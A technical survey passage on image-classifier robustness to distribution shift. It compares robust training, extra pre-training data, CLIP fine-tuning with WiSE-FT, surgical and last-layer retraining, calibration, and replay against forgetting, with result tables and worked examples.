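| ObjectNet | Objects with varied rotations, backgrounds and viewpoints | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 1,109 single frames from videos | 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust | 2,530 single frames from YouTube videos | 0.83 |

A network's accuracy on ImageNet almost perfectly predicts its accuracy on ImageNetV2, whatever its design. People label the two datasets about equally well, so networks' lower accuracy on ImageNetV2 is not simply due to bad labels or pictures that are impossible to classify.

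The next table shows that the methods from the corruption experiments did little to change this. Its corruption column averages results over 38 corruption types, so the figures differ slightly from those for ImageNet-C.

| ResNet-50 training | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, corrupted images | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 |
| Stylised and ordinary images, then ordinary only | 76.7% | 44.0% | 0.0 |
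| AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.5 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 53.9% | +0.7 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together add 16.7 points on corrupted images but only 0.7 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, where an ordinary ResNet-50 loses about 13 points. BN adaptation gained at most 0.6 points on the same photographs.

Across all the models with robust training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and −0.01 with effective robustness on ObjectNet. The correlation was higher for the two sets of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted natural robustness better than the average across corruptions did. But models trained on brightened or blurred pictures were not much more robust to new photographs,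 so these corruptions may be useful for testing but not for training.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, argue that the choice of corruptions partly explains the weak correlation. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs, changes of lighting and colour distortions, and built thousands of small test sets from them. The average correlation with ImageNetV2 was 0.69 for test sets with six corruptions from only two categories, 0.75 for those with one corruption from each of the six categories, and 0.79 for those with three from each. These figures are not directly comparable with 0.24, because Laugros and colleagues correlate the raw drop in accuracy. Better models tend to lose less on every test, which could produce much of the correlation.

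ImageNet-A behaves differently because it contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 therefore score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing among the dataset's 200 classes. Among more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. This sharp bend in the results comes mostly from how the photographs were selected, so a large gain on ImageNet-A may mean only that a model makes different mistakes from ResNet-50. Robust training made little difference on ImageNet-A.

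### Why adversarial training gained 6.7 points and lost 8.5

Adversarial training replaces training images with versions altered to mislead the model. For each image, the program searches for the pixel changes, within a small limit, that most increase the model's loss. The model then trains on the altered image with its original label.

Taori and colleagues tested these models on neighbouring video frames that look alike to people. Ordinary accuracy is accuracy on one chosen frame per video. The shifted score counts a video as correct only if the model correctly labels that frame and all the similar frames around it (up to 20). On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. Yet the adversarially trained ResNet-50s scored on average 8.5 points below an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same test (a relative robustness of −8.5).

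Both figures can be true because they use different comparisons. Effective robustness compares an adversarially trained model with ordinary models that are equally inaccurate on the chosen frames. Adversarial training makes predictions steadier from frame to frame, so the model beats those ordinary models. But it lowers accuracy on the chosen frames, probably because it makes the model rely less on fine patterns that are informative but easy to disturb.

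The 6.7 points are an average over all the adversarially trained models, and the figure for the ResNet-50s alone is 4.3. If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies on the baseline, the lower accuracy on single frames should have caused a drop of 4.3 + 8.5 = 12.8 points, of which steadier predictions recovered 4.3. On YTBB-Robust, steadier predictions nearly made up for the lower single-frame accuracy, with an average effective robustness of +4.9 across all the adversarially trained models and a relative robustness of −0.7 for the ResNet-50s.

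On the first test, the ordinary network is the better choice for an operator who needs correct labels. Adversarial training makes more sense if someone might alter images deliberately, which is a separate security problem.

### Where robust training carried over

Robust training did much better on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. DeepAugment and AugMix together had an effective robustness of +11.2 points. One adversarially trained network, with added layers that remove noise from its internal features, reached +22.7 and also beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points. This is probably because renditions change texture and colour, which these methods vary during training. ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in less obvious ways that no one has turned into a training augmentation.

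Training on JPEG compression also helped on single frames from YTBB-Robust, with an effective robustness of +5.4 points and a relative robustness of +6.3. Online video is compressed, which may explain the gain, but training on Gaussian noise also helped, by about four points. These gains are weaker evidence than the ImageNet-R result, because the baseline fits YTBB-Robust less well and the gains did not appear on the other natural tests.

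Robust training also has a practical advantage that a comparison of accuracies leaves out. It requires no target images and works from the first shifted picture, whereas a phone app that receives one photograph from each user may never have a suitable batch for BN adaptation. Robust training can reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs only slightly, or even increase it, as AugMix did when it raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 77.5%. A developer who expects noise, blur or changes of style therefore has good reason to use robust training, even though it barely helps with ImageNetV2.

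### Larger and more varied training data

Training on more data was the only approach that increased effective robustness on several natural shifts, but it did not always work.

| Model | Additional training data | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet pictures from 11,000 classes | +2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | Instagram pictures | +1.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | 300 million Google pictures | +1.1 |
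| ResNet-101 | 300 million Google pictures | −0.2 |
| BiT, a wide ResNet-101 | A larger ImageNet collection | −1.4 |

The gains are small for such large collections. Noisy Student's drop was 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6, a gain of 1.1. The two networks that used Google's pictures had different results, so the amount of data cannot fully explain the gains. Noisy Student used self-training, and it was the only model with extra data to combine high accuracy with substantial effective robustness on neighbouring video frames.

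Taori and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the amount of training data by training on random fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to 1/32, and on subsets of 500, 250 and 125 classes. Smaller sets made the models less accurate but did not change their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. A random half of ImageNet contains the same kinds of photograph as the whole, so these experiments changed the number of pictures without adding new sources or conditions. Extra data may also help only beyond ImageNet's size, which the experiments could not test.

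Later work on CLIP supports the first explanation. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) cites research that found that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from the diversity of its training pictures.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) found that, as a rule of thumb, pre-training can help when a model fails under a shift because it extrapolates poorly, but not when it fails because its training data are biased. Poor extrapolation can occur when a model trained on daytime pictures receives pictures taken at night. Training data are biased when, for example, most waterbirds appear on water. A pre-trained network may have useful features for birds in any setting, but fine-tuning on biased pictures still encourages reliance on the background. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning on a very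 small set without the bias could give a much more robust model than fine-tuning on a large, varied set with it.

### Which methods help with which shift

To control exactly what changes, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, built shifts from datasets in which each image has known attributes. Suppose the task is to name a shape and the other attribute is its colour. They created three kinds of training set:

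- **Spurious correlation:** nearly all hearts are red and nearly all squares are blue.
- **Scarce subgroups:** only a handful of the shapes are red.
- **Unseen data:** none of the shapes are red.

In the test set, every combination is equally common. They compared 19 methods on six datasets and trained more than 85,000 models.

| Method | Spurious correlation | Scarce subgroups | Unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|
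| Standard ImageNet augmentation | Consistent gain | Some gain | Among the best |
| Learned augmentation (CycleGAN) | Best | Some gain | Consistently good |
| Pre-training on ImageNet | Consistent gain | Best | Among the best |
| Extra weight on difficult examples (JTT) | Not consistent | Not consistent | Not consistent |

CycleGAN is an image generator that learns to change one attribute and keep the others, such as turning a red heart blue. Its images supply the combinations of attributes missing from a spuriously correlated training set. JTT trains an ordinary classifier, then trains a second one with more weight on the examples that were hard for the first, in the hope that these come from rare groups. In tests by Wiles and colleagues, neither JTT nor BN adaptation consistently beat ordinary training.

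Results varied widely between datasets, which averages do not show. Random colour changes were essential on two sets of simple objects but harmful on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. Inverting the colours helped on two datasets and hurt on three. Pre-training was not the best method for unseen data on Camelyon17 or iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera pictures. On Camelyon17, augmentation or a method that trains features to look the same across hospitals did best. AugMix and similar augmentations performed poorly when the training set was small, whereas pre-training and learned augmentation remained effective.

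The choice of label also affects how the methods compare. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, the methods performed differently when models had to name a shape in an unseen colour, but all were almost perfect when models had to name the colour of an unseen shape. Wiles and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot choose the best method in advance from the dataset alone.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 26 methods and to shifts that occur together. The table gives average accuracy on five datasets with controlled shifts and three real ones: iWildCam, Camelyon17 and satellite photographs. GroupDRO and BPA both give more weight to groups on which the model does badly.

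| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pre-trained | Real, from scratch | Real, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Augmentation, average of four kinds | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| GroupDRO | 63.3% | 81.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% |
| BPA | 60.0% | 75.7% | 40.4% | 62.2% |

Pre-training on ImageNet helped every method. Augmentation did not help on the real datasets when training started from scratch, but it added 6.7 points to a pre-trained network, so the two are worth combining. The weighting methods gained little, even though they target uneven groups. Spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, and adding a second shift to it barely worsened results.

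Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helps with one shift usually helps with others. Wiles and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion. However, the finding by Jeon and colleagues is about averages across datasets, and a method that does well on average can still fail on tissue slides.

### Fine-tuning large image-text models

CLIP can label pictures without task-specific training by choosing the class name whose text best matches the image, which is called zero-shot classification. Fine-tuning CLIP on labelled source images usually raises its accuracy, but may remove some of the robustness that came from its varied training data. *The Geometry of Robustness* gives recent figures for one version of CLIP, fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet photographs in every row except the first.

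| Version | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketches | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.4% | 61.9% | 48.3% | 77.6% | 50.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 70.6% | 45.1% | 65.6% | 36.6% |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5% | 73.1% | 51.6% | 75.1% | 47.6% |

In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning raised scores by 13 points on ImageNet and almost nine on ImageNetV2, but lowered them by 12 points on ImageNet-R and more than 13 on ImageNet-A. Testing only on ImageNetV2 would not have revealed these drops.

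WiSE-FT recovers most of the loss by averaging the model's weights before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) × θ_original + α × θ_fine-tuned

With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. The averaged model is no slower to run, and in this comparison it beat the fully fine-tuned model on all five test sets. A newer method limits how far fine-tuning can change the model's internal features. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that this method reached 82.9% on ImageNet and had the best average on the shifted sets among the methods it compares.

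Results from 2025 and 2026 therefore support Taori and colleagues' conclusion that varied training data is a strong source of robustness. They also show that careless fine-tuning can lose that robustness, and that the benefits are larger than the one or two points that extra data gave on ImageNetV2 in 2020.

These benefits shrink when the pictures are unlike those on the web. Jeon and colleagues tested seven zero-shot models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, and found an average accuracy of 82.3% on the controlled datasets but 32.2% on the real ones. On Camelyon17, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-4o reached 58%. Rewording the question changed the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, from 49% to 86% on simple shapes. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

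Fine-tuning on an unfamiliar task does not guarantee robustness to mild changes in that task. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP models could be nearly perfect on source images yet lose more accuracy than models trained from scratch when the images changed slightly in a way that was rare in CLIP's pre-training. Further training on that change made the CLIP models much more robust.

They also found that success at one strength of shift is a poor predictor of success at the next. They trained ResNet-50s on clean and very slightly noisy handwritten digits, then picked the models that did best at the fourth of ten noise levels. These models were 97.4% accurate at that level, 84.0% at the fifth and 54.8% at the sixth.

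### Small training sets

Many developers have only a few thousand labelled images. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) tested pre-trained models with one to about 13 training images per class on ImageNet, 1,370 to 25,931 images on iWildCam, and 3,000 to 30,000 on Camelyon17. They usually froze the network and trained only a new classifier on top. The table gives accuracy on shifted images, averaged over three sizes of training set.

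| Starting model | Five ImageNet shifts | iWildCam, new cameras | Camelyon17, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 57.4% | 16.8% | 51.6% |
| CLIP, new classifier | 27.5% | 19.1% | 77.3% |
| DINO, ImageNet pictures without labels | 22.0% | 19.8% | 84.3% |
| Labelled pictures from a larger ImageNet collection | – | 16.9% | 81.1% |

On the ImageNet shifts, CLIP did far better with no further training than with a new classifier trained on a few pictures per class. The classifier started from random weights and had to learn 1,000 classes, while the zero-shot version already had a text description of each one. On tissue images that advantage disappeared, and DINO did best even though it was pre-trained on far fewer pictures. No single model was best on all three datasets.

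Methods that improve robustness when data is plentiful could also fail when it is scarce. Singh and colleagues found that only WiSE-FT with CLIP improved both effective and relative robustness at every data size on all three datasets. On Camelyon17 this required α = 1, which keeps only the fine-tuned weights in the formula above, so weight averaging cannot explain the gain there.

In their results, effective robustness alone would also be misleading for zero-shot CLIP. With the full iWildCam training set as the comparison, the model had an effective robustness of +8.5 points but a relative robustness of −23.2. It did well for a model with such low ordinary accuracy, but it is a poor choice for a developer who has labels. On Camelyon17, the baseline explained only half of the variation between models, so Singh and colleagues recommend prioritising relative robustness there.

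### Calibration of fine-tuned models

A model that loses accuracy does less harm if its confidence falls too. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, using images such as mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and wildlife pictures. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pre-trained models such as CLIP and DINOv2 were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch on both ordinary and shifted images, whichever calibration correction was used. A separate test indicated that pre-training, not the larger size of the networks, caused the improvement.

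Pre-trained models still needed their confidence corrected. The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's class scores by a constant T chosen on held-out source images. With only two classes, if the scores are 2 points apart, the model gives the leading class a probability of 88%. Setting T = 2 reduces the gap to 1 and the probability to 73%, but doesn't change the predicted label.

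When T is fitted on held-out source images, it suits source images, so the model can remain overconfident after a shift. Roschewitz and colleagues got better results by supplementing the held-out set with about 10% as many pictures of textures, which were unrelated to any of the tasks. This improved calibration under shift, even for medical images, and needed no target data. On some datasets it worsened calibration on unshifted images, so a developer has to decide whether calibration on shifted or unshifted images matters more.

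Changing the training objective is an alternative when nobody will correct the model afterwards. The best version combined label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the correct class slightly below 100%, with entropy regularisation, which rewards less certain predictions, the opposite of TENT's objective. The combination halved the calibration error under shift on two of the natural-image tasks for models trained from scratch.

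Averaging the predictions of three fine-tuned models, after temperature scaling each one separately, gave the best calibration overall but takes three times as much computation as a single model. The texture pictures often made the calibration of these averaged predictions worse, so they are useful only with a single model.

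## Retraining on a few labelled images

Robust training requires a developer to anticipate a shift in the images. Once shifted images have arrived, the developer can instead label some of them and fine-tune the model on those. But a ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, and there may be only a hundred labelled images. The model can fit all hundred perfectly and still do badly on new ones, so it matters which weights the developer changes.

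### One block of layers or all of them

Lee and colleagues compared ways of fine-tuning on nine shifts. They trained each model on source images, then fine-tuned it on a small labelled target set. In some runs they updated every layer. In others they used what they call surgical fine-tuning, updating one block of neighbouring layers and freezing the rest.

Seven of the shifts fall into three groups:

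- **Changed pixels:** CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, at the highest severity.
- **New subtypes:** Living-17 and Entity-30, where the classes stay the same but their members change. A model that learned "vegetable" from some kinds of vegetable has to recognise others.
- **Changed links between features and labels:** CIFAR-Flip reverses the numbering of the CIFAR-10 classes, so class 0 becomes class 9 and class 1 becomes class 8. Waterbirds and CelebA contain spurious correlations. In CelebA, the model has to say whether a celebrity is blond, and only 1% of the training pictures show blond men.

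| Shift | Untouched | All layers tuned | Best single block tuned | Position of best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First |
| ImageNet-C | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First |
| Living-17 | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | Middle |
| Entity-30 | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle |
| CIFAR-Flip | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last layer |
| Waterbirds | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Last layer |
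| CelebA | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |

(The starting figures for Waterbirds and CelebA are well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they are probably for the worst group of images.)

Most of the gain comes from having labels, rather than from choosing which block to retrain. Choosing the right block adds about eight points on CIFAR-Flip and four on CelebA, but less than one on ImageNet-C and Living-17. Retraining with labels also helps much more than BN adaptation, which reached only 31.5% accuracy on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions in Jang and Chung's tests.

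Lee and colleagues explain the pattern by where each shift enters the model. Corruption changes the input to the first filters, but the later layers would still work if those filters produced their usual outputs. A new kind of vegetable has familiar edges and colours and belongs to an existing class, so the middle layers need to learn new combinations of parts. When only the labels change, the features are as good as before, but the last layer has to connect them to different classes.

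In one experiment, researchers damaged the network instead of the images. They added noise to the weights of one block in a CIFAR-10 network, then tuned each block in turn. Tuning only the damaged block helped most when that was the first block. It restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for tuning the whole network and 33.7% for tuning only the last layer. When a later block was damaged, tuning that block beat tuning the whole network by less than one percentage point.

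### Why tuning everything can overfit

Lee and colleagues also proved simple versions of these results for a network with two layers:

f(x) = v · ReLU(Bx)

B contains the first layer's weights and v the last layer's. If a shift multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A, replacing B with BA⁻¹ cancels it:

v · ReLU(BA⁻¹Ax) = v · ReLU(Bx)

Changing v alone may not be enough. Suppose the model computes v × ReLU(Bx), where x is a single positive number, B = 1 and v = 2. If the shift reverses the sign of x, as in a photographic negative, the ReLU outputs 0 for every image, and no value of v can restore the differences between them. If instead the inputs stay the same and the correct outputs change sign, setting v to −2 solves the problem. Changing only B cannot solve it, because 2 × ReLU(Bx) is never negative.

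This shows why tuning only the wrong layer can fail. Tuning every layer includes the right one, but it is still less accurate than tuning the right one alone. To explain this, Lee and colleagues removed the ReLU and studied f(x) = v(b · x), where v is a single number.

Suppose, for example, that the correct output is 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₃. In the source images x₃ is always 0, and training has produced v = 1 and b = (2, 3, 0). In the target images x₃ varies too. Only two labelled examples are available. One has x₁ = 1, the other has x₃ = 1, and all their other values are 0.

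If the developer tunes only b, it becomes (2, 3, 4), which is correct everywhere. The labelled examples have no x₂, so tuning leaves its weight at 3.

If the developer tunes both layers, correcting the error on x₃ increases both v and the third value of b. Training in very small steps keeps v² − (b₁² + b₂² + b₃²) constant, here at −12. Training ends with v at about 1.79 and b at about (1.11, 3, 2.23). Both labelled examples are now correct, since 1.79 × 1.11 is about 2 and 1.79 × 2.23 is about 4. But the model now multiplies x₂ by 1.79 × 3, or about 5.4, instead of 3, which was correct before retraining. The developer can't detect this new error from the labelled examples.

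The general proof works the same way. There are enough labelled images to cover the new directions but too few to cover all the old ones. With high probability, tuning the first layer then reaches zero error on the target distribution, while tuning both layers never does. The theorem shows that such shifts exist, not that they are common. It also depends on labels being scarce. On CIFAR-10-C, tuning early layers helped with as few as one labelled image per class, and its advantage over tuning all layers shrank as Lee and colleagues added labels.

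### Tissue slides and satellite images

Lee and colleagues used CLIP's vision transformer for the other two shifts, which are natural. They trained it on about 450,000 tissue images from Camelyon17, then adapted it to a new hospital with 100 labelled images, split equally between the two classes. They used another 100 to choose the settings. For FMoW, which contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building or land use, they trained the model on 520,000 images, then adapted it to images from Africa with 62 labelled examples.

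The table also shows the results of replacing SGD, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, with a newer rule called AdamW. Each rule was used for both the source training and the fine-tuning.

| Layers tuned | Camelyon17, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMoW, SGD | FMoW, AdamW | FMoW, AdamW, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 96.2% | 35.5% | 41.7% | 50.3% |
| All | 92.3% | 96.4% | 38.9% | 29.2% | 52.9% |
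| Embedding | 95.6% | 96.9% | 36.0% | 41.8% | 50.1% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 95.0% | 39.8% | 26.7% | 51.6% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 96.6% | 44.9% | 46.1% | 52.4% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 96.7% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 52.3% |

The results with SGD fit the explanation. On Camelyon17, where lighting differs between hospitals, the best layer to tune was the embedding, which turns image patches into the numbers that later layers process. Tuning the last three blocks worked best on FMoW, where the shape and spacing of buildings differ between regions.

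The choice of layers appears less important with AdamW. On Camelyon17, the model reached 96.2% before tuning, higher than any SGD model after tuning, and tuning the best layer added only 0.7 points. A developer might therefore gain more from better source training than from choosing the block carefully. On FMoW, tuning the last three blocks still worked best for the smaller model, and tuning everything cut its accuracy by more than 12 points. For the larger model, tuning everything was slightly better, but the differences were within the variation between runs.

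### Choosing the layers and counting the labels

Lee and colleagues found the best block by trying each one and comparing the results on held-out labelled target images. This requires a separate fine-tuning run for every block. They also tested automatic rules that need only one run. The more successful rule, Auto-RGN, uses the ratio

‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

where θ is a set of weights, g is the gradient of the loss for those weights, and the bars denote the size of each. A large ratio means that the labelled images call for a large change relative to the weights' current size. Auto-RGN rescales the ratios to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies each set's learning rate by the result.

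Auto-RGN did at least as well as tuning every layer on all seven shifts in the first table, but its largest gain was 1.8 points. On CelebA it gained nothing, while trying every block gained four points. The other rule, which froze layers whose gradients varied too much between images, reached only 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip, compared with 85.9% for tuning every layer.

Beating full tuning is also a weak test of a selection rule, as *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) shows. It used a rule based on gradients for misclassified images to choose three of a network's seven groups of layers to retrain. Retraining these groups improved the model, but when the experiment was extended to all 35 possible sets of three, the rule's choice ranked 11th, no better than picking at random. The experiment aimed to correct errors on ordinary test images, so the result may not carry over to distribution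 shift.

The number of labels in these experiments ranged from 62 for FMoW to 5,000 (five per class) for ImageNet-C. A developer needs further labels to choose the settings and check the result. If a model gets 90 of 100 test images right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 84% to 96%. A hundred labels may therefore be too few to tell which of two good versions is better, even if they are enough to improve a model.

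### Peach leaves in an orchard

Cánovas-Rodríguez, González-Illán and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification*, compared fine-tuning methods on field images. They trained 14 networks on 1,366 public images of healthy and damaged leaves, then collected 180 leaf images in a Spanish orchard. They scored the networks by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages the classes equally. A perfect score is 1. Without fine-tuning, the networks averaged 0.211 lower on the orchard images than on the public ones.

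Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on 80% of the orchard images. The table shows macro F1 on the rest for five of the networks. The head, the final part of the network, turns features into classes. CBAM is an added module that gives more weight to some channels and parts of the image.

| Network | Untouched | Head only | Last layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
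| DenseNet121 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| EfficientNetB3 + CBAM | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| InceptionV3 + CBAM | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.32 |

Tuning everything was best for nine of the 14 networks, and tuning the last layers was best for the other five. Tuning only the head was worst for 12. This suggests that the features had to change, although the short training schedule may also have suited the head poorly. No network had only its early layers tuned, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would have worked better for a change of light and camera.

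The test set had only about 37 leaves. The orchard images included seven leaves damaged by chewing insects, so one or two of those would have been in the test set. If there was only one, whether the model classified it correctly could change the macro F1 by about 0.25, which is as large as many of the differences in the table.

### Retraining the last layer against a spurious correlation

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that a model often doesn't need complete retraining even if it identifies waterbirds by the water behind them. They trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird to different degrees, then tested them on ordinary test images and on the same birds against plain grey.

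| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

All three networks recognised the birds about equally well once the background was gone. They had learned the right features, but the last layer gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

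For example, suppose a waterbird adds 1 to the score and a landbird subtracts 1, while a water background adds 2 and a land background subtracts 2. The model predicts "waterbird" if the total is positive. A waterbird on land scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the model misclassifies it. When every combination of bird and background is equally common in the training set, the background doesn't help predict the label, so training drives its weight towards 0. The same picture then scores about 1, and the model classifies it correctly.

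Kirichenko and colleagues turn this into a repair:

1. Train the network normally on all the training images.
2. Remove the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Take held-out images with known backgrounds, and select equal numbers from each combination of bird and background.
4. Train a new last layer on them. Repeat this with ten random selections and average the weights.

The main alternative, Group DRO, changes the original training. It minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

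min over the model, max over the groups, of the average loss within the group

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* (2023) points out that Group DRO needs group labels for every training image, while retraining the last layer needs them only for a smaller set. In the next table, mean accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, mean | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, mean |
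|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| New last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Retraining the last layer works about as well as Group DRO and needs far fewer group labels. Both methods reduce mean accuracy, because the background is a useful clue wherever the old correlation still holds. A developer who expects the correlation to continue and cares only about mean accuracy has no reason to stop the model from relying on the background.

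The repair works only if the frozen layers contain the right features. Without ImageNet pre-training, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 6.9% to 53.9%. Training all the layers from scratch on the small balanced set gave 35.6% on Waterbirds, which was worse than leaving the model alone, and 77.8% on CelebA. Retraining the last layer also does little to repair corruptions. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained it on ordinary and stylised ImageNet pictures, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.8% to 40.7%, while training the whole network on the same mixture gave 45.7%.

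In *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar reported that retraining the last layer could help even without group labels, which can be expensive, and that balancing the classes was sometimes enough. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why by separately varying the balance of groups in the training set and in the held-out set used for retraining. They found significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set.

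A method called AFR improves the balance without needing background labels. It weights each held-out image by e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the original model gave to the correct class and γ is a constant. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one from the same class with p = 0.9. Waterbirds on land tend to have a low p, so they gain influence. The method still needs a class label for every held-out image.

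### What the labels add

In CIFAR-Flip, the labelling rule changes, and unlabelled images contain no information about the change. BN adaptation has nothing to correct, and entropy training would only make the model more confident in its wrong answers. A new last layer trained on labelled examples can learn the new rule.

Spurious correlations cause a similar problem. Unlabelled bird pictures can be divided by bird or by background, and the pictures alone don't show which the developer wants. A picture of a waterbird on land, labelled "waterbird", shows that the developer wants to divide them by bird. BN adaptation doesn't use labels, and in tests by Zhao and colleagues it lowered accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds.

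With corruptions, labels are useful but less essential, since new statistics already undo part of the damage.

### Forgetting the original images

A model fine-tuned for new conditions may become worse in the old ones. Upadhyay (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Test-Time Training (UT3) for Efficient On-the-fly Domain Adaptive Dense Regression*, gives an example with a model that estimates the distance to each point in a road scene. The model was trained on KITTI, a set of real driving videos, and Upadhyay fine-tuned copies of it on simulated scenes at night, in fog and in rain. The error is measured relative to the true distance, so an error of 0.115 means the estimates are off by 11.5% on average.

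| Fine-tuned on | Error in the new conditions, before | Error in the new conditions, after | Error on the original roads, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.322 | 0.263 | 0.462 |
| Fog | 0.301 | 0.203 | 0.397 |
| Rain | 0.281 | 0.197 | 0.411 |

Before fine-tuning, the model's error on the original roads was 0.115. Fine-tuning on night scenes reduced its error at night by 0.059 but raised its error on the original roads by 0.347, to above the untouched model's error at night. Some of this increase may come from the move from real to simulated images, since the new scenes were simulated as well as set at night.

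The cause is the same as in the two-layer example, where the weight on x₂ rose from 3 to 5.4. Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the new images, but that loss does not penalise new errors on the old images.

Changing only a few weights doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. In *Adapt, But Don't Forget*, Khan, Ganeriwala and colleagues (2025) took a model that finds lane markings on city roads and tuned fewer than 2,000 of its weights, all of them constants that the network adds to its outputs. When they adapted it to curving roads, it still scored 78.6 out of 100 on the city roads. When they adapted it to airport taxiways, where the markings usually run down the middle of the picture, its score on the city roads fell to 19.2, and it reached only 21.2 on the taxiways.

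### Replaying old images

The standard remedy is replay, which mixes stored images from earlier conditions into the new training batches. In the two-layer example, one stored picture with x₂ = 1 would be enough. As v rose, training on that picture would lower the second value of b, and the product of the two would stay at 3.

*Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging* (Perkonigg, Hofmanninger and colleagues, 2021) tested replay on a model that outlines parts of the heart in MRI scans. The model first trained on images from Siemens scanners, then received a stream of labelled images that changed gradually to GE, then Philips, then Canon. The replay memory held 128 images. The table gives the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match.

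| Training | Siemens | GE | Philips | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens images only | 0.797 | 0.763 | 0.792 | 0.763 |
| Updated without replay | 0.781 | 0.726 | 0.789 | 0.848 |
| Replay, random memory | 0.786 | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.847 |
| Replay, varied memory | 0.802 | 0.762 | 0.807 | 0.840 |
| All images at once | 0.822 | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.852 |

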